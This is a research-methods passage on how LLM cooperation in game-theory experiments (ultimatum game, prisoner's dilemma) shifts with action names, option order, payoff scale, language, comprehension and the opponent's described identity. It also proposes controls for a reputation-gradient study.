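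In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but people often reject low offers anyway. In Bin Tareaf's altered version, the second player gets 40 points for rejecting, and so scores more by rejecting any offer below 40.

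Only one of the 12 models, a small distilled version of DeepSeek R1, switched from rejecting to accepting at the right point. It was also the only model in the set trained for reasoning. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 30 or less but accepted offers of 33 and 37, although it would have earned more by rejecting them. Its cutoff was close to the one people use in the ordinary game, so a model can reproduce a familiar human result even when the incentives no longer support it.

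To apply this to reputation, researchers could reverse the payoffs in a one-shot trial and leave out the score. A stranger with a history full of Ds would then be generous. A model that responds to conduct should favour that stranger, while one that relies on the usual meanings of the letters should favour a stranger with many Cs. Bin Tareaf also asks models, outside the game, whether they can name the experiment, which would identify those that recognized it.

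### Renamed actions and reordered options

Removing the game's name may have little effect if its usual vocabulary remains. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* compares several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, each played for 50 rounds between two copies of the same model. The table shows the first player's cooperation rates when the models answered without reasoning.

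| Version | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed, payoffs doubled plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models kept cooperating without the name, and stopped cooperating consistently only when the words Cooperate and Defect were removed. Removing the name was enough to change Llama-3-8B's behaviour. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) cites earlier work that seems to conflict with these results, in which changing the story around a game had little or no effect. One explanation may be that a new story matters less than new names for the actions.

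The order of the options can also affect cooperation. When Bin Tareaf reversed only the order of the two actions in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama-3.1-8B, one of SODE's instruction-tuned models. SODE's template always lists C first.

An order effect of this kind is the same for high and low scorers, but it limits how large the gradient can be. If a model cooperates in a share m of these trials, split equally between high and low scorers, its gradient can't exceed the smaller of 2m and 2(1 − m). Llama-3.1-8B cooperated in 94% of rounds in Bin Tareaf's standard version, which would limit its gradient to 12 points. After a fall of 40 points, to 54%, the limit would be 92 points. A model might therefore seem to ignore reputation in one order and respond strongly to it in the other.

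Bin Tareaf also compared changes of form, such as reordering the actions or rewriting the history as a story, with changes of content, such as adding moral language. Across his experiments, changes of form had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons and changes of content in 56 of 111. Researchers still can't know in advance which changes of form will have an effect.

One of the content changes, asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step, lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points. Some of the difference between SODE's two classes of models could therefore come from the instruction to write a thinking block, which only the reasoning models received.

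Randomizing the names and order of the options in every trial would prevent a fixed preference from shifting all the results in one direction. Some recent experiments don't do this. For example, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always calls the options A and B and puts A first, and notes that the effect of this is unresolved.

### Language and the size of the payoffs

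Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the game, but models may still react to the larger or smaller numbers. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in English and Vietnamese, with the original payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

GPT-4o became more selfish as the numbers got smaller, Mistral Large did the opposite, and Claude showed no clear pattern. Models also often changed their behaviour between languages. In a related public goods game, cooperation was up to 29 percentage points higher in English than in Vietnamese. The results for other languages are hard to use because the paper's main text associates Arabic and Vietnamese with constant defection, while its appendix associates English with constant defection and Vietnamese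 with unconditional cooperation.

The payoffs in this game were penalties, which the models were supposed to keep as low as possible. The table shows the model's own penalty.

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Model chooses A** | 6 | 0 |
| **Model chooses B** | 10 | 2 |

A always brings a lower penalty than B, so A is defection and B is cooperation. If a model mistakes the penalties for rewards, B always earns more, and the table is still a prisoner's dilemma but with the two actions reversed. A selfish model that made this mistake would choose B, and the researchers would record it as cooperating.

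Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude made this mistake in Vietnamese with the smallest payoffs. Han and colleagues, from the same research group, later found that the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe penalties but tell the model to maximize its reward. Differences in results between languages may therefore come partly from different instructions.

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, in five languages. They used ten payoff sizes, from a hundredth to a thousand times the original, and collected 200,000 decisions. Payoff size alone again changed cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions for different models.

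Han and colleagues also told each model that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told that they were selfish. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told that they were cooperative. Perhaps the models misread small penalties as rewards. The researchers checked that their software scored the choices correctly, but not whether the models understood the game.

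If the size of the numbers can reverse the effect of such a direct instruction, it might also change or reverse the effect of a stranger's record. A reputation gradient measured with one set of payoffs and in one language may not hold for other payoffs or languages. SODE's trials could test the effect of payoff size by using payoffs of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 in some trials and 500, 300, 100 and 0 in others. In private trials, a model that responds only to the structure of the game and the stranger's record should behave the same with both sets.

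### Checking what a model has understood

A more direct approach is to ask the model about the prompt. Fontana and colleagues did this with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 during 100-round games. They asked about the rules (for example, the lowest payoff a player can get in a round), the history (what a player did in round 5) and running totals. The models answered most types of question with 80% to 100% accuracy. Fontana and colleagues also used the answers to improve the prompt before measuring cooperation.

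In a reputation test, similar questions, asked in separate runs, might be:

- How many points do you get if you choose D and the opponent chooses C?
- How often has the opponent chosen D in the history?
- Does a higher score mean that the opponent has cooperated more or less?
- Will your choice change your own score?

The whole difference between reasoning and instruction-tuned models in SODE's main comparison could reflect how well they read the prompt. If a model reads high scores as low and low scores as high in a share e of trials, its gradient is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Suppose both classes of model respond to reputation equally strongly and the reasoning models never make this mistake. The instruction-tuned models would then need to make it in only 15% of trials to lower their gradient from 0.532 to 0.372.

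Correct answers to comprehension questions don't show that a model uses the information when it chooses. A model may also interpret the standard game correctly but not an altered one. In Ong's reversed version, GPT-4o's written reasoning included the new prison terms for mutual cooperation and mutual defection but still had a lone defector going free. Researchers should therefore repeat their comprehension questions for every version of the prompt.

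### A person or another AI

SODE's prompts call the other player an "opponent" or a "co-player" without specifying whether it is a person or an AI. The model may assume either, and the assumption could affect its choice. Points might matter to a person who gets paid for them, but have no obvious value to a program. A model that believes it is playing a copy of itself may also expect the copy to make the same choice. It would then be choosing between 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and could cooperate for that reason alone.

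A bad record might then lower cooperation because it suggests that the stranger isn't a copy, or is a copy that tends to defect. The model would be responding to evidence of similarity, not to how the stranger had treated others.

The existing experiments can't show whether the opponent's identity matters. De Melo and colleagues presented the partner as a human participant, while Tewolde and colleagues had models play one another, but their games and instructions also differed in many other ways. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) offers a closer comparison, with two prompts for the same repeated game. One refers only to "players", and the other refers to "another participant" and "the other person". But the second prompt also renames the actions "cooperate fairly" and "exploit the other person for personal gain", so any difference in cooperation could come from the moral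 language.

A proper test would change only the description of the opponent, for example to "a person who will be paid for their points", "another AI model" or "a copy of you". Each version should include strangers with good and bad records, because the opponent's identity could change the overall cooperation rate, how much cooperation depends on the stranger's record, or both. In the public trials, researchers should also specify whether future opponents are people or AIs, since a model's reputation with one group might affect its choices when its reputation with the other does not.
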